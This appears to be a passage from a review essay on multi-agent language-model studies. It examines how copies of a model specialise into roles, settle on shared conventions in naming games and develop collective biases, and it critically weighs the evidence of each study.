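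Li works through a first round in a rising market. Two learners happen to choose the same method, the best one for that regime. Random noise adds 0.07 to one learner's score and takes 0.02 from the other's, so the first wins, 0.97 to 0.88. The winner's estimate for that method in rising markets moves from 0.50 to 0.67, and its recorded affinity for rising markets moves from 0.25 to 0.33. The winner is then more likely to pick that method, and so to win again, the next time the market rises.

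Over 500 rounds, small leads of this kind turn the learners into specialists. In Li's example, the winner of that first round ends with 82% of its affinity on rising markets, while others favour falling, flat or volatile ones. (These trajectories look more like an illustration than the log of a run. Li's formula gives the first learner a specialization score of 0.52, but the table of trajectories lists 0.71.)

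The score is one minus the entropy of a learner's affinities, divided by the largest entropy possible:

SI = 1 − H(α) / log R,

where α is the learner's distribution of affinity over regimes and R is the number of regimes. A generalist scores 0 and a learner devoted to one regime scores 1. Li ran thirty trials in each of six domains, including cryptocurrency prices, weather and city traffic. The mean score was 0.747, compared with 0.127 when learners chose methods at random.

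Most of that difference depends on an extra rule. Learners received a bonus for forecasting in the regime where they already had the highest affinity, which directly rewarded them for keeping their existing preference. Without the bonus the mean was 0.329, so only about a third of the rise above random choice remained. Li argues that competition causes specialization and that the bonus merely speeds it up. The result without the bonus supports the weaker claim that competition of this kind can produce some specialization by itself. Li also claims that the bonus would achieve nothing without competition, but acknowledges that the study did not test an ensemble of learners that do not compete.

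Losers in this competition learn nothing, so they cannot catch up by copying what worked, which helps protect the winner's niche. Li expects specialization to weaken if several learners can win a round, but this is untested. Specialization should also fail if one method is best in every regime, or if there is only one regime. With only one regime, every learner would become an expert in the same thing, and the score would not reveal this because it is calculated for each learner separately. Better evidence that the population spread out is that specialists regularly used 87% of the available methods on average.

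Three standard algorithms for training several learners together produced much less specialization, averaging 0.167 over four of the domains. Li argues that this is because the algorithms optimize a shared objective, which drives the learners towards similar behaviour. Li did not tune these algorithms for the task, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Copies of a language model could enter a similar loop if a harness gave each job to the agent with the best record at that kind of work and stored the resulting experience only in that agent's memory. An early lucky success would then bring the agent more work of the same kind. Li's experiment makes this plausible but does not show that language-model agents would learn enough from their memories for a lead to grow.

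### Crowding

Crowding makes an option less attractive as more agents choose it, so it tends to spread identical agents across different options. It doesn't determine which agent takes which option.

In the El Farol bar problem, people enjoy an evening at the bar unless too many others go. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed twenty agents running on GPT-4o at random points on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable with twelve or more agents inside. The prompt described the bar and the agent's position, but set no task and offered no reward. Only agents inside learned whether the bar was crowded. Agents could message others nearby if both were inside or both outside.

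At first the agents split into two groups, one entering the bar and one gathering outside. Many of those outside later went in, but in the run that Takata and colleagues describe in detail, some stayed out for all 1,000 steps. Agents inside chose to stay where they were in 76.5% of their actions, but this fell to 42.4% when crowding made the bar uncomfortable.

The agents still did not solve the problem. In all ten runs, attendance tended to settle slightly above twelve, the simulation's threshold for a crowded bar. Takata and colleagues see the agents as behaving like humans by accepting a result that is good enough. A simpler reason may be that nothing in the prompt made comfort more important than company, and the agents' messages from inside a crowded bar were often enthusiastic.

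The behavior of the agents outside the bar is harder to interpret. They chose to stay put 39.0% of the time when the bar was not crowded and 81.2% of the time when it was. Takata and colleagues treat this as sensible waiting, but these agents were not told whether the bar was crowded and exchanged no messages with the agents inside. They may have heard about the crowding from agents that had left the bar. Crowding may also have come late in a run, when the agents still outside were those that had already settled there.

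Agent 18 appeared to take on a helping role when it left the crowded bar with a message that it was moving "to create more space". This comes from a single run and may not show a role. If twenty agents leave the bar at random, one of them will leave more often than the others, and the model's training will lead it to give a considerate reason. To show that Agent 18 had a role, a study would need to find that it left in response to crowding more consistently than expected by chance.

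Attendance has the same limitation as role entropy. It would average twelve whether the same twelve agents were always inside or all twenty came and went at random, each spending 60% of its time there.

Agents did behave somewhat consistently. When the bar first became crowded, those that stayed for the next fifty steps had already spent longer inside than those that left. They may have stayed because their memories contained more about the bar, or just because they were further from its edge, since an agent moves only one square at a time. A larger bar would remove the pressure to leave. To keep that pressure but prevent a lasting split between agents that stay and agents that leave, an experimenter would have to disrupt whatever kept the same agents inside.

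### Memory of one's own past

Memory is the most likely cause of specialization in the El Farol simulation. All twenty agents began with an empty memory. At each step, the model wrote a note of up to 280 characters for each agent, which the harness pasted into that agent's next prompt. An agent that started near the bar would read about its plans to go in, while one that met a group outside might read that it was waiting for friends. The model is good at continuing what it reads, so the next note will probably develop the same story.

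Takata and colleagues mapped the agents' messages and notes by meaning. The messages fell into three clusters, which matched whether the agent was heading for the bar, waiting outside or enjoying the evening inside. These clusters were not roles, because a single agent could produce all three kinds of message at different times. Conversation apparently drew the agents towards a common way of speaking, but their private notes differed more from agent to agent.

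The same team had earlier studied agents without preset personalities. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) report that the agents came to differ in behaviour, emotions and personality type as they interacted, and that the differences varied with spatial scale. The agents also invented things that were not there, and used a wider range of words once they shared these inventions. This suggests one way a chance difference can start, since an imagined event in one agent's message changes the prompts of only the agents that receive it.

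Neither of these two studies tests what causes the agents to specialize. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), which proposes a different design, criticizes them for establishing individuality by observation and leaving its cause implicit. A simple test would be to swap two agents' notes halfway through a run. If an agent that had always stayed outside went into the bar after receiving a regular's note, its role would depend on memory. If it stayed outside, its position or its neighbours would matter more.

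A simulation of agents with very short memories shows how varied behaviour can arise without such a record. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a classic model in which agents gather energy from a grid and die when they run out. They tested reproduction only with GPT-4o-mini. Every agent had the same prompt, which described the available actions but set no goal. Agents used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay in place and 150 to reproduce. They kept information in memory for only three steps.

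Most agents reproduced soon after reaching 150 units of energy, while a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first. Masumori and Ikegami describe these as diverse reproductive strategies, ranging from immediate to conservative. They also fitted the curve σ² = 1.06 μ^1.80 to the mean (μ) and variance (σ²) of each agent's energy at reproduction. The curve resembles Taylor's law, a relationship biologists find in animal populations.

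The curve gives reason to doubt that these were settled strategies. For an agent that averaged 300 units, it implies a standard deviation of about 175, so the agent would reproduce with 200 units on one occasion and 500 on another. That does not look much like a conservative policy, and an agent with a three-step memory could hardly keep to any policy. The variety may come largely from the agents' surroundings, because an agent in a rich patch can gather a lot of energy before the model happens to choose reproduction. The agents also had no reason to reproduce at different energy levels from their neighbours, so the variety was not a division of work.

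At the other extreme, agents can have months of memory. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents with internet access for about twelve weeks. Each agent could rewrite the files describing its identity and policies, which the harness loaded each time the agent resumed. The researchers measured how well each agent's output could be distinguished from the others'. In self-directed work, this separation rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. In conversation it remained near zero, much as messages in the bar converged while notes did not.

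OpenLife is only a contrast to the other experiments, because its six agents were not all copies of one model. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4. The team also changed the system during the run, for instance by removing an instruction against pursuing independent goals. Still, the two Claude agents ended up with quite different pastimes, one writing essays and the other composing over a thousand pieces of music. The separation score pools all six agents. Calculating it separately for the Claude pair and the Gemini pair would show how much copies diverged, but not whether memory or the changes to the system caused the divergence.

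### Separating complementary roles from random variety

| Study | Model | Agents | What was the same at the start | Reward | Measure | Result | Length and runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | Model, harness and, in one version, skills | Payoff set by the scarcest good | Lock-in within each agent | 0.972 with equal skills, 0.985 with complementary ones | 30 rounds, 5 runs per version |
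| Li | None (statistical learners) | 8 | Everything | Only the best forecast counts | Specialization within each learner | 0.747 with the bonus, 0.329 without | 500 rounds, 30 trials per condition |
| Takata and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20 | Everything except name and position | None | Attendance, actions, meaning of messages and notes | Attendance slightly above the limit, some agents always outside | 1,000 steps, 10 runs |
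| Masumori and Ikegami | GPT-4o-mini | A growing population | Prompt | None, but agents need energy to live | Energy at reproduction | Wide variety between and within agents | 200 steps |
| Masumori and colleagues | Four model families | 6 | The basic harness | None, but agents have a budget | Separation of agents' outputs | Rises in self-directed work, near zero in conversation | About 12 weeks, 1 deployment |

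Several of these measures can be high when agents merely differ from one another, or when each agent behaves consistently. A division of labour also requires the differences to be complementary, as when one villager cooks and another fetches water. A villager who always hums and one who always whistles differ just as reliably, but they haven't divided any work.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for this fit with a method called partial information decomposition. It asks how much the agents' choices tell us about the outcome for the group, and whether that information sits in single agents or only in their combination. For two agents with choices X₁ and X₂, and an outcome Y, the total divides into four parts:

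I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy.

Redundancy is information that each agent's choice provides on its own. Unique information is available from only one agent's choice. Synergy is information available only from both choices together.

Suppose two agents succeed if exactly one of them fetches water, and each decides by tossing a fair coin. One agent's action gives no information about whether they succeed, but the two actions together determine it, so all the information about the outcome (1 bit) is synergy. Yet these agents are not coordinating, and they fail half the time. If both agents instead follow the same signal, and the outcome follows it too, all the information is redundancy. The agents are then perfectly aligned but have no separate roles. A group that works well should show some synergy and some redundancy, because its members need to respond to a common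 goal and also contribute different things.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* applies this to a guessing game, summarized in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026). The agents do not know how many others are playing or what they guess. After each round they learn only whether the group as a whole was too high or too low. This is awkward for copies because if they all respond to "too high" in the same way, the group may overshoot in the other direction.

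Riedl gave control groups plain instructions, gave each agent a persona in a second condition, and asked agents to think about the other agents in a third. Agents in the control groups showed strong synergy over time but little alignment with one another, so they did not much resemble a team. In the other two conditions, agents showed stable individual differences. Groups improved only when they had both synergy and redundancy. Neither predicted success alone, but their interaction did, with a coefficient of 0.24 (p = 0.014).

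The result in the control groups is more informative about copies. Common feedback and a shared goal were not enough to make them divide the task. The prompt helped the groups with complementary roles, so their results show that such roles are useful but not that interaction creates them.

Another control for such tests is to shuffle the data, building artificial groups from the records of agents that never played together but received similar feedback. Any synergy that remains after the shuffle comes from the shared feedback or from chance, while the rest must have depended on the agents in the real groups adjusting to one another.

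The method cannot detect roles that are completely fixed. If one agent always fetches water, the other never does, and they always succeed, then nothing varies and every term in the equation is zero. The method works best while choices and outcomes are still changing, as they are in the El Farol bar. Takata and colleagues recorded every action in their ten runs, so they could test whether some agents stayed outside because the others were in.

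## How a population settles on a shared convention

Copies of a model that have to divide work need something to make them behave differently, but in a naming game they only need to choose the same name. Their identical weights help, since two copies that favor the same name match more often than chance. Agreement across a whole group still needs explaining, because each agent meets one other agent at a time, none of them can see the group, and the available names are equally good.

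### The minimal naming game

The simplest version of the game involves no language model. Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, describes N agents that have to agree on a name for one object. Each keeps a list of possible names, which is empty at the start. At every step, the program picks two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer, and applies these rules:

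1. The speaker picks a name at random from its list and passes it to the hearer. If its list is empty, it invents a new name.
2. If the hearer already has that name, the interaction succeeds, and both agents delete every other name from their lists.
3. If the hearer doesn't have it, the interaction fails, and the hearer adds the name to its list. The speaker's list stays as it was.

A run goes through three phases. At first, speakers have empty lists and invent names. An agent that hears a name before its first turn as speaker never has to invent one, so a group of N agents produces only about N/2 different names. In the middle phase, each failure copies a name from the speaker's list to the hearer's, so the lists grow. In the last phase, the lists overlap enough for successes to become common. Each success shortens the lists, and the group moves quickly to a state in which every agent has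 the same single name.

Common names have an advantage. A name on 60% of the lists succeeds with about 60% of hearers, and each success can delete rarer names from both agents' lists. A name that disappears from every list can't come back, because agents invent names only when they have none.

The number of pairwise interactions a population of N agents needs to settle on a shared convention grows roughly as N^1.5. Researchers often count in population rounds instead. One round is N interactions, so each agent takes part in two per round on average. The number of rounds needed grows roughly as √N, so a group four times as large needs about twice as many.

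Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The spontaneous emergence of conventions*, had people play a naming game. According to the Daily Pennsylvanian's *the name game* (2015), each participant saw a picture of a human face and gave it a name while a partner did the same, earning money if the names matched and paying a penalty if they didn't. Participants had no incentive to agree as a group and no information about what the group was doing, but when any two of them could be paired, one name became dominant.

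### Twenty-four copies and ten letters

Ashery and colleagues adapted the game for language models. Both agents choose at the same time, so there is no speaker or hearer. They pick from ten letters, which the harness lists in a new random order each time. Instead of a list of names, each agent's prompt contains a record of its last five interactions, showing both letters and the points it received. Both agents gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

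The harness randomly paired the 24 agents in each population. The prompt describes "a multi-round partnership game" of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2, and it doesn't mention a population or identify partners. An agent that has met five different partners therefore reads their choices as those of one player.

The prompt asks which letter Player 1 should pick and tells the model to think step by step, but it requires the letter before the reason so that the model's own reasoning can't influence its choice. The harness also limits replies to six tokens (pieces of text), which leaves almost no room for a reason. The agents' choices are thus close to immediate reactions to the record in the prompt.

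Ashery and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each population ran on a single model. Early on, matches were rare and several letters were about equally popular, but then one letter quickly took over. By population round 15 (360 interactions, or about 30 per agent), populations of every model except Llama 2 had settled on a shared letter. Llama 2, the oldest of the four, took longer. The winning letter varied from run to run, although some letters won far more often than others.

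They also tried larger populations and more letters, using only Llama 3. Populations of up to 200 agents agreed in about as many population rounds as populations of 24, whereas under the √N rule they would need nearly three times as many at 200. The fixed set of letters may explain the difference, since agents in the minimal game first have to discard the N/2 names they invented.

Populations also agreed when they could choose from all 26 letters, but this is a weaker check than it seems because Llama 3 initially preferred "A", which left little disagreement for interaction to resolve.

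In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), two of twelve models never formed a convention. The other ten formed one faster than the minimal naming game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. Qwen2.5-7B, the slowest of the ten, was about twice as fast, and the quickest model was 28 times as fast, or about 74 interactions. If its population had 24 agents, as in the paper's test of established conventions, each had played only about six times. Agreement that fast suggests that the agents may have shared a favourite from the start.

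### From keeping and switching to agreement

Ashery and colleagues looked for the local rule behind these results by giving Llama 3.1 only two letters, Q and M. An agent that matched its partner in its first interaction chose the same letter in the next one 99.4% of the time, and an agent that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. They report that the other models behaved similarly after a match.

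In the minimal game, the rules make an agent discard all other names after a success. With Llama agents, this behaviour comes from the model instead. The prompt does not require an agent to keep a letter that worked, and the harness offers every letter again each time.

When agents have only two letters to choose from, switching after a mismatch is the same as copying the partner. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, could distinguish the two because their agents chose among ten letters. They compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. Under fictitious play, an agent chooses the letter that its partners have played most often within its memory. Under reinforcement learning, it chooses the letter that has earned it the most points on average.

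Suppose an agent plays M and its partner plays Y. Under fictitious play, the agent would then choose Y. Under reinforcement learning, M has a value of −50 and every untried letter has a value of 0, so the agent would move away from M but would not favor Y over the other eight letters. Fictitious play predicted the agents' choices better than reinforcement learning at every memory length Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested. Agents apparently respond to a mismatch by copying their partners, not just by trying another letter.

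Copying the last partner can't produce agreement by itself. If agents remember only one interaction, keep their letter after a match and copy their partner after a mismatch, then a matched pair changes nothing and a mismatched pair swaps letters. Either way, the number of agents using each letter stays the same, so a population split 12 to 12 would remain split, apart from changes caused by occasional slips. For one letter to become more common, one agent in a mismatched pair has to switch while the other keeps its letter.

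Longer memories make this possible. For example, suppose four agents, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, choose between J and M. They follow a simplified form of fictitious play in which each agent plays the letter its partners have played most often or, in a tie, the one it saw most recently. Their first choices are random. Ann and Cara happen to start with J, and Ben and Dan with M.

| Interaction | Choices | Result | What each agent would play next |
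|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann J, Ben M | Mismatch | Ann M, Ben J |
| 2 | Ben J, Cara J | Match | Ann M, Ben J, Cara J |
| 3 | Ben J, Dan M | Mismatch | Ann M, Ben J, Cara J, Dan J |
| 4 | Cara J, Dan J | Match | Ann M, Ben J, Cara J, Dan J |
| 5 | Ann M, Cara J | Mismatch | All play J |

In the first interaction, Ann and Ben swap letters. By the third, Ben has seen J twice and M once, so he stays with J. Dan has seen only J, so he switches to it. The same thing happens in the fifth interaction. Cara has seen J twice before and now sees M from Ann, so she stays with J. Ann has seen each letter once and switches to J, the more recent one. After that, any two agents who meet choose the same letter.

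The four agents began evenly divided, and the order of their meetings decided the outcome. If Ann had met Dan in the second interaction, they would have matched on M. Ann could then have switched Cara to M. If Cara had next matched with Dan, he would have seen M twice, enough to keep using it when he met Ben. Ben would have switched, and all four would have ended with M.

In a larger population, a letter that is slightly more common by chance produces more matches. Agents that use it accumulate more consistent memories, so they switch letters less often when they meet an agent that uses a different one.

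Real agents follow this simplified rule only roughly. In their third interaction, Llama 3.1 agents that had matched once and then failed to match switched in 94% of cases if they had been playing Q and 84% if they had been playing M, so one earlier success did little to prevent switching at that stage. Agents with more past successes were less likely to switch. Ashery and colleagues report that as a population approaches agreement on the letter it tends to favour, its agents soon reach a state of memory in which they rarely deviate from that letter.

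### What the prompt and the training contribute

The motive to match comes from the prompt, which states the payoffs, tells each player to maximize its own points and calls the game a partnership. The prompt also says that examining the history is important. So the experiment doesn't show that copies of a model are inclined to agree with one another. Ashery and colleagues found that agents often treated the partner as an opponent, and sometimes accepted a loss to make the partner lose points too.

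The prompt doesn't give the group a goal, though, and it doesn't favour any letter. An agent that follows it perfectly tries only to match Player 2. Interaction produces agreement among all 24 agents as a side effect of many such attempts. An explicit reward may not always be necessary either. Ashery and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents reached agreement without any incentive, although only in groups of limited size.

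Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise a different objection, arguing that the rules mechanically favour agreement because agents cut their list of words to the last one that matched. This is true of the minimal game, but Ashery and colleagues describe no such list in their version, where agents see a record of recent interactions and can choose any letter. Still, their agents keep a successful letter 99.4% of the time, which has much the same effect as deleting the others, so Barrie and Törnberg are right about what makes agreement likely.

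Their main objection is that models may be recalling the game from training. Ashery and colleagues had already tried to reduce this risk by rewriting the prompt as a list of bullet points and as a narrative, and by replacing the letters with random six-character strings. They used only strings for which the model had almost no initial preference for one over another. Populations of 24 Llama 3 agents reached agreement in all these versions.

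The random strings make it unlikely that agreement depends on familiar labels, since the training data can hardly have shown people settling on one meaningless string over another. The reworded prompts are less convincing because both still describe two players, a reward of 100 points for choosing the same action and a loss of 50 for choosing different ones. A model that recognises a coordination game in one format would probably recognise it in another. All these checks used one model, so they provide little evidence about Claude.

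Recognising the game could affect the results if the model knows that groups in naming games reach agreement, or if it knows how a sensible player behaves in a repeated coordination game. Knowing that groups agree would not help an agent much, because its prompt doesn't mention a group and nothing it has read could tell it which letter the other 23 agents will use. It would help a great deal to know how to play, because an agent needs little more than to keep using a letter that matches its partner's and to copy the partner's letter when the two differ.

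The supplement by Ashery and colleagues includes data that bear on where this behaviour comes from. It reports choices from a version of Llama 3.1 that had learned to continue text but hadn't gone through fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. This version behaved very differently. Averaging their figures for the second interaction shows that it kept a successful option 58% of the time and switched after a failure 44% of the time, so the result of the previous interaction had little effect on its choice.

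The version without fine-tuning was trained on the same kind of text about games and conventions, but this was not enough to produce the keep-or-switch rule. Fine-tuning may have taught the model the rule, or only to act on the instructions and history in its prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the version without fine-tuning ran in a compressed form and chose between random strings rather than Q and M. Ashery and colleagues published only its individual choices, so it is unclear whether a population of such agents would settle on a shared convention.

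A harder test would hide the structure of the game as well as its wording. For example, agents could learn the payoffs only from experience, without being told that matching earns points. If populations still agreed, it would be more difficult to attribute the result to the model recognising a familiar game.

### When agreement slows or splits into local groups

In the experiments by Ashery and colleagues, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert instead placed 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in eight different networks, where each agent could interact with only three neighbours. The agents chose from ten letters, for which the model showed no detectable initial preference, and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. The payoffs were the same as before. Each combination of network and memory had 18 runs of 1,600 interactions, enough for every pair of neighbours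 to meet about 67 times.

In four of the networks, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call decentralized, short paths connect most agents. The four that they call centralized have more tightly knit clusters and longer paths between them. (No agent has more neighbours than any other, so "clustered" is a better description.)

| Network and measure | Memory of 2 | Memory of 5 | Memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
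| Decentralized, share of matches at the end | 99.6% | 91.5% | 85.2% |
| Clustered, share of matches at the end | 94.2% | 90.6% | 89.1% |
| Decentralized, interactions before settling | 419 | 482 | 615 |
| Clustered, interactions before settling | 926 | 284 | 190 |

The bottom two rows show how long the number of letters in use took to settle at its final level, which was not always one. Clustered networks with a memory of 10 settled fastest, but into local groups that used different letters. Longer memory left more letters in use at the end in both kinds of network, and clustered networks kept more than decentralized ones.

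A high share of matches can hide this kind of split. Each network has 24 links between neighbours. If one part of a network always uses J, the rest always uses M, and only one link joins them, 23 of the 24 links (96%) produce matches even though the population has two conventions.

Such a border holds more firmly when agents have longer memories. If a border agent has two neighbours that always play J and one that always plays M, and it follows the rule of the four-agent example, it plays M 33% of the time with a memory of 2, 21% with a memory of 5 and 14% with a memory of 10. An agent with a short memory often tries M, which gives that letter a chance to spread across the border. With a long memory, it mostly repeats J and so usually fails to match the neighbour that plays M.

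The results fit this explanation. In all eight networks, agents that connected otherwise separate parts of the network matched less often than the rest, and the disadvantage was smallest when agents had a memory of 2. Agents whose neighbours were also neighbours of one another matched more often, particularly when memories were long.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert didn't include a population in which all 16 agents could meet one another. Their results therefore show that the type of network matters, but not how much of the disagreement would remain in such a population. They also gave 240 of the agents' histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% and 94.2% of cases. But these models didn't play full games, in which small differences in individual choices could add up.

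A population can agree on a convention even when each agent has few neighbours. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, each with a memory of 5. Calling a language model for every choice would have cost too much, so they used choice probabilities extracted from four models, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The agents chose between two words, such as "he" and "she". For 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, the agents reached agreement in every run, including on random networks where each agent had four neighbours.

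Agreement usually took longer on the sparse networks. QwQ agents with four neighbours took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as those in a fully mixed population, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours, they took at most 1.8 times as long. GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents also took longer on sparse networks, while the Llama results varied by word pair.

The other two combinations were Llama populations, one choosing between "old" and "young" and the other between "less" and "more". They failed to agree even when every agent could meet every other. For one of these pairs, a sparse network produced agreement, as long as agents kept meeting the same neighbours. So a sparse network can either help or hinder agreement. Random networks have few tight clusters to protect a local convention. This suggests that the local groups in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment survived more because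 of clustering than because agents had few neighbours, though the two studies also used different models and numbers of options.

People seem to find it harder to agree on sparse networks. According to Passaro and colleagues' summary, participants in Centola and Baronchelli's human experiment formed no general convention on random networks with four neighbours each, or when they could meet only those nearest to them along a line. But the simulated agents had up to 100,000 population rounds to agree, far more than any human group could play.

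Agreement can also fail because of how agents respond to what they hear. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, used the minimal game, with its speakers, hearers and word lists, but let a language model make the hearer's decision. After a "yes", both agents kept only the speaker's word. After a "no", the hearer added the word to its list if it wasn't already there. A model could err by saying no to a word on its list, which prevented a success, or by saying yes to an unfamiliar word, which discarded every word already on its list.

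Let π be the probability that the hearer says yes to a word it has, and φ the probability that it says yes to one it lacks. In the minimal game, π = 1 and φ = 0. De Nobili and colleagues calculate that when two words remain in a large population, it moves towards agreement if

3π − 2φ − 1 > 0.

If hearers never accept an unfamiliar word, they need to recognise a familiar one more than a third of the time. If they always recognise familiar words, the condition holds for any φ below 1.

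The experiments ran 150 agents on three small models. Mistral 7B rarely made errors. Llama 3.1 8B often accepted unfamiliar words at high temperatures, which delayed agreement. Phi-3 made the opposite error and rejected words already on an agent's list. At the lowest temperature, the Phi-3 agents still had about seven different words in circulation after 90,000 interactions, and they had not agreed when the simulation ended at 175,000. By then each agent's list held at least 30 words on average. The paper's abstract nonetheless claims that populations always reached agreement.

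These results are the opposite of what the condition predicts. At the lowest temperature, Phi-3 recognised familiar words about 75% of the time, well above the threshold, and the population got stuck. At the highest temperature, it recognised them about 30% of the time, slightly below the threshold, and the population agreed quickly. The condition applies only to the last stage of the game, when two words are left, which the stuck population never reached. Also, 150 agents can drift into agreement by chance even when the average tendency is against it.

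The prompt may have caused some of the errors. It asked "Do we add w to the list?", with the new word in place of w, but the program added the word only if the model said no. A model that took the question literally would have said yes to unfamiliar words and lost its list each time. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that the wording could change the error rates, but they didn't test other versions, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the three models is due to the models themselves.

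## Why a group can favour an option its members do not

In the naming games of Ashery and colleagues, some letters became the convention far more often than others, although a match on any letter earned the same points. The model's existing preferences, such as Llama 3's preference for "A", cannot explain all of these cases, because populations also settled repeatedly on letters for which single agents had shown no preference. In later simulations, populations even settled on words that single agents tended to avoid.

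### Measuring bias in an agent and in a group

Individual bias is an agent's preference among equivalent options before it has interacted with anyone. To measure it, Ashery and colleagues gave each model the game's prompt with an empty history thousands of times and counted its choices. They called a model biased if a fair coin would produce such an uneven split less than 5% of the time.

Collective bias is a population's tendency to settle on one of several equivalent options more often than individual bias alone would explain. Measuring it means running the whole game many times from empty memories and counting which option wins. The option that wins more often is the strong convention, and its alternative is the weak one. With the letters Q and M, M was the strong convention for all four models:

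| Model | Agents with no history that chose M | Runs that M won |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% of 5,000 | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% of 10,000 | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% of 10,000 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% of 10,000 | 26 of 40 |

None of the four models showed a significant individual bias. Llama 3 gives the clearest evidence that the group did not simply magnify a preference too small to detect. Its agents chose M slightly less than half the time, so magnifying their preference should have made Q win. For Llama 3.1, an undetected individual preference for M is harder to rule out.

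The evidence for Claude is weak. A fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, so the Claude populations would count as unbiased by the test used for single agents. The same applies to the Llama 3 populations that chose between F and J, where F won 24 of 40 runs. When the options were X and Y, or Alice and Bob, one option in each pair won all 40 runs.

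With ten letters, individual Llama 2 and Claude agents again showed no significant preference, while individual Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents showed one. Populations of every model favoured certain letters, including some that agents had been less likely to pick at the start.

### Memories that mirror each other

To find out where the bias came from, Ashery and colleagues recorded how Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M after each history an agent was likely to have. At the first interaction, it chose M 50.8% of the time. At the second, agents nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, whether it was Q or M. Averaged over the four equally likely histories, agents chose M 48.7% of the time, which Ashery and colleagues treat as no preference (p = 0.110). If anything, the average leans towards Q, and they point out that extrapolating from it would wrongly predict that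 Q would win.

The preference for M appears at the third interaction. An agent's first result almost determines its second choice, so only eight histories are likely. They form four pairs, and swapping Q and M turns one history in a pair into the other. If an agent's choices depended only on matching, it would choose M after one history as often as it chose Q after the other. For example, if it chose M 80% of the time after one, it would choose M 20% of the time after the other. The two probabilities of choosing M would therefore add up to 1.

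| History | Chance of M | Mirror image | Chance of M | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played M, met Q, then played Q, met M | 0.848 | Played Q, met M, then played M, met Q | 0.549 | 1.397 |
| Matched on Q, then played Q, met M | 0.936 | Matched on M, then played M, met Q | 0.159 | 1.095 |
| Matched on M twice | 0.999 | Matched on Q twice | 0.011 | 1.010 |
| Played Q, met M, then matched on M | 1.000 | Played M, met Q, then matched on Q | 0.004 | 1.004 |

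The eight probabilities average 0.563, so the agents now choose M 56.3% of the time. The pair in the top row accounts for nearly four fifths of the excess over 50%. Both agents in that pair have failed twice and have seen each letter once from a partner. The one whose latest partner played M copies that partner 84.8% of the time, while the one whose latest partner played Q does so only 45.1% of the time.

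So Llama 3.1 does prefer M, but the preference shows mainly when an agent's history gives conflicting evidence about which option to choose. An agent with no history has just as little basis for choosing, yet it chooses evenly, so the preference isn't a general rule for breaking ties. Ashery and colleagues do not explain why the model behaves differently in the two cases.

### How a small lean grows

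A simplified population shows how a preference of this kind can take over. Let m be the share of agents choosing M. Two agents that meet both choose M with probability m², and they choose different letters with probability 2m(1−m). Suppose that agents keep their letter after a match, and that after a mismatch each agent chooses M with probability r. The share choosing M next time is then

m′ = m² + 2m(1−m)r = m + 2m(1−m)(r − ½).

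If r is 0.5, the share stays the same on average. If r is 0.7, about the average for the two agents in the top row of the table, the share rises from 50% to 60%, then to 70%, 78% and 85%. After eight interactions per agent, it reaches 98%. The growth slows only because fewer pairs disagree.

Real agents follow this rule loosely, because Llama 3.1 leans that strongly towards M only after two failures in a row. But agents in a running population sometimes meet more experienced partners, who already favour M, so Ashery and colleagues consider 56.3% a conservative estimate.

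They also checked whether the preference comes from fine-tuning. The version of Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning already favoured Q over M with no history, by 52.5% to 47.5%, so they instead gave it two random strings that it chose about equally often. It chose one string 50.6% of the time at the first interaction and 63.0% at the second. For the third they report 59.2%, although the sixteen probabilities they list average 62.7%.

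The result suggests that fine-tuning is not necessary for a preference to appear once agents have memories. But the preference takes a different form in this version of the model. After every possible first interaction, the model favoured the same string, even if it had just matched on the other one, so having any single interaction in the prompt apparently tipped it towards that string. After matching on the other string twice, however, it chose the favoured one only 39.1% of the time.

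The way Ashery and colleagues chose the strings may have contributed to the preference. They drew random pairs until they found one that the model treated evenly when the history was empty. A model that favours some strings over others can treat a particular pair evenly under one prompt but favour one of the two strings under a longer prompt. Testing many such pairs would show how often this happens.

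### Replacing the model with a table of probabilities

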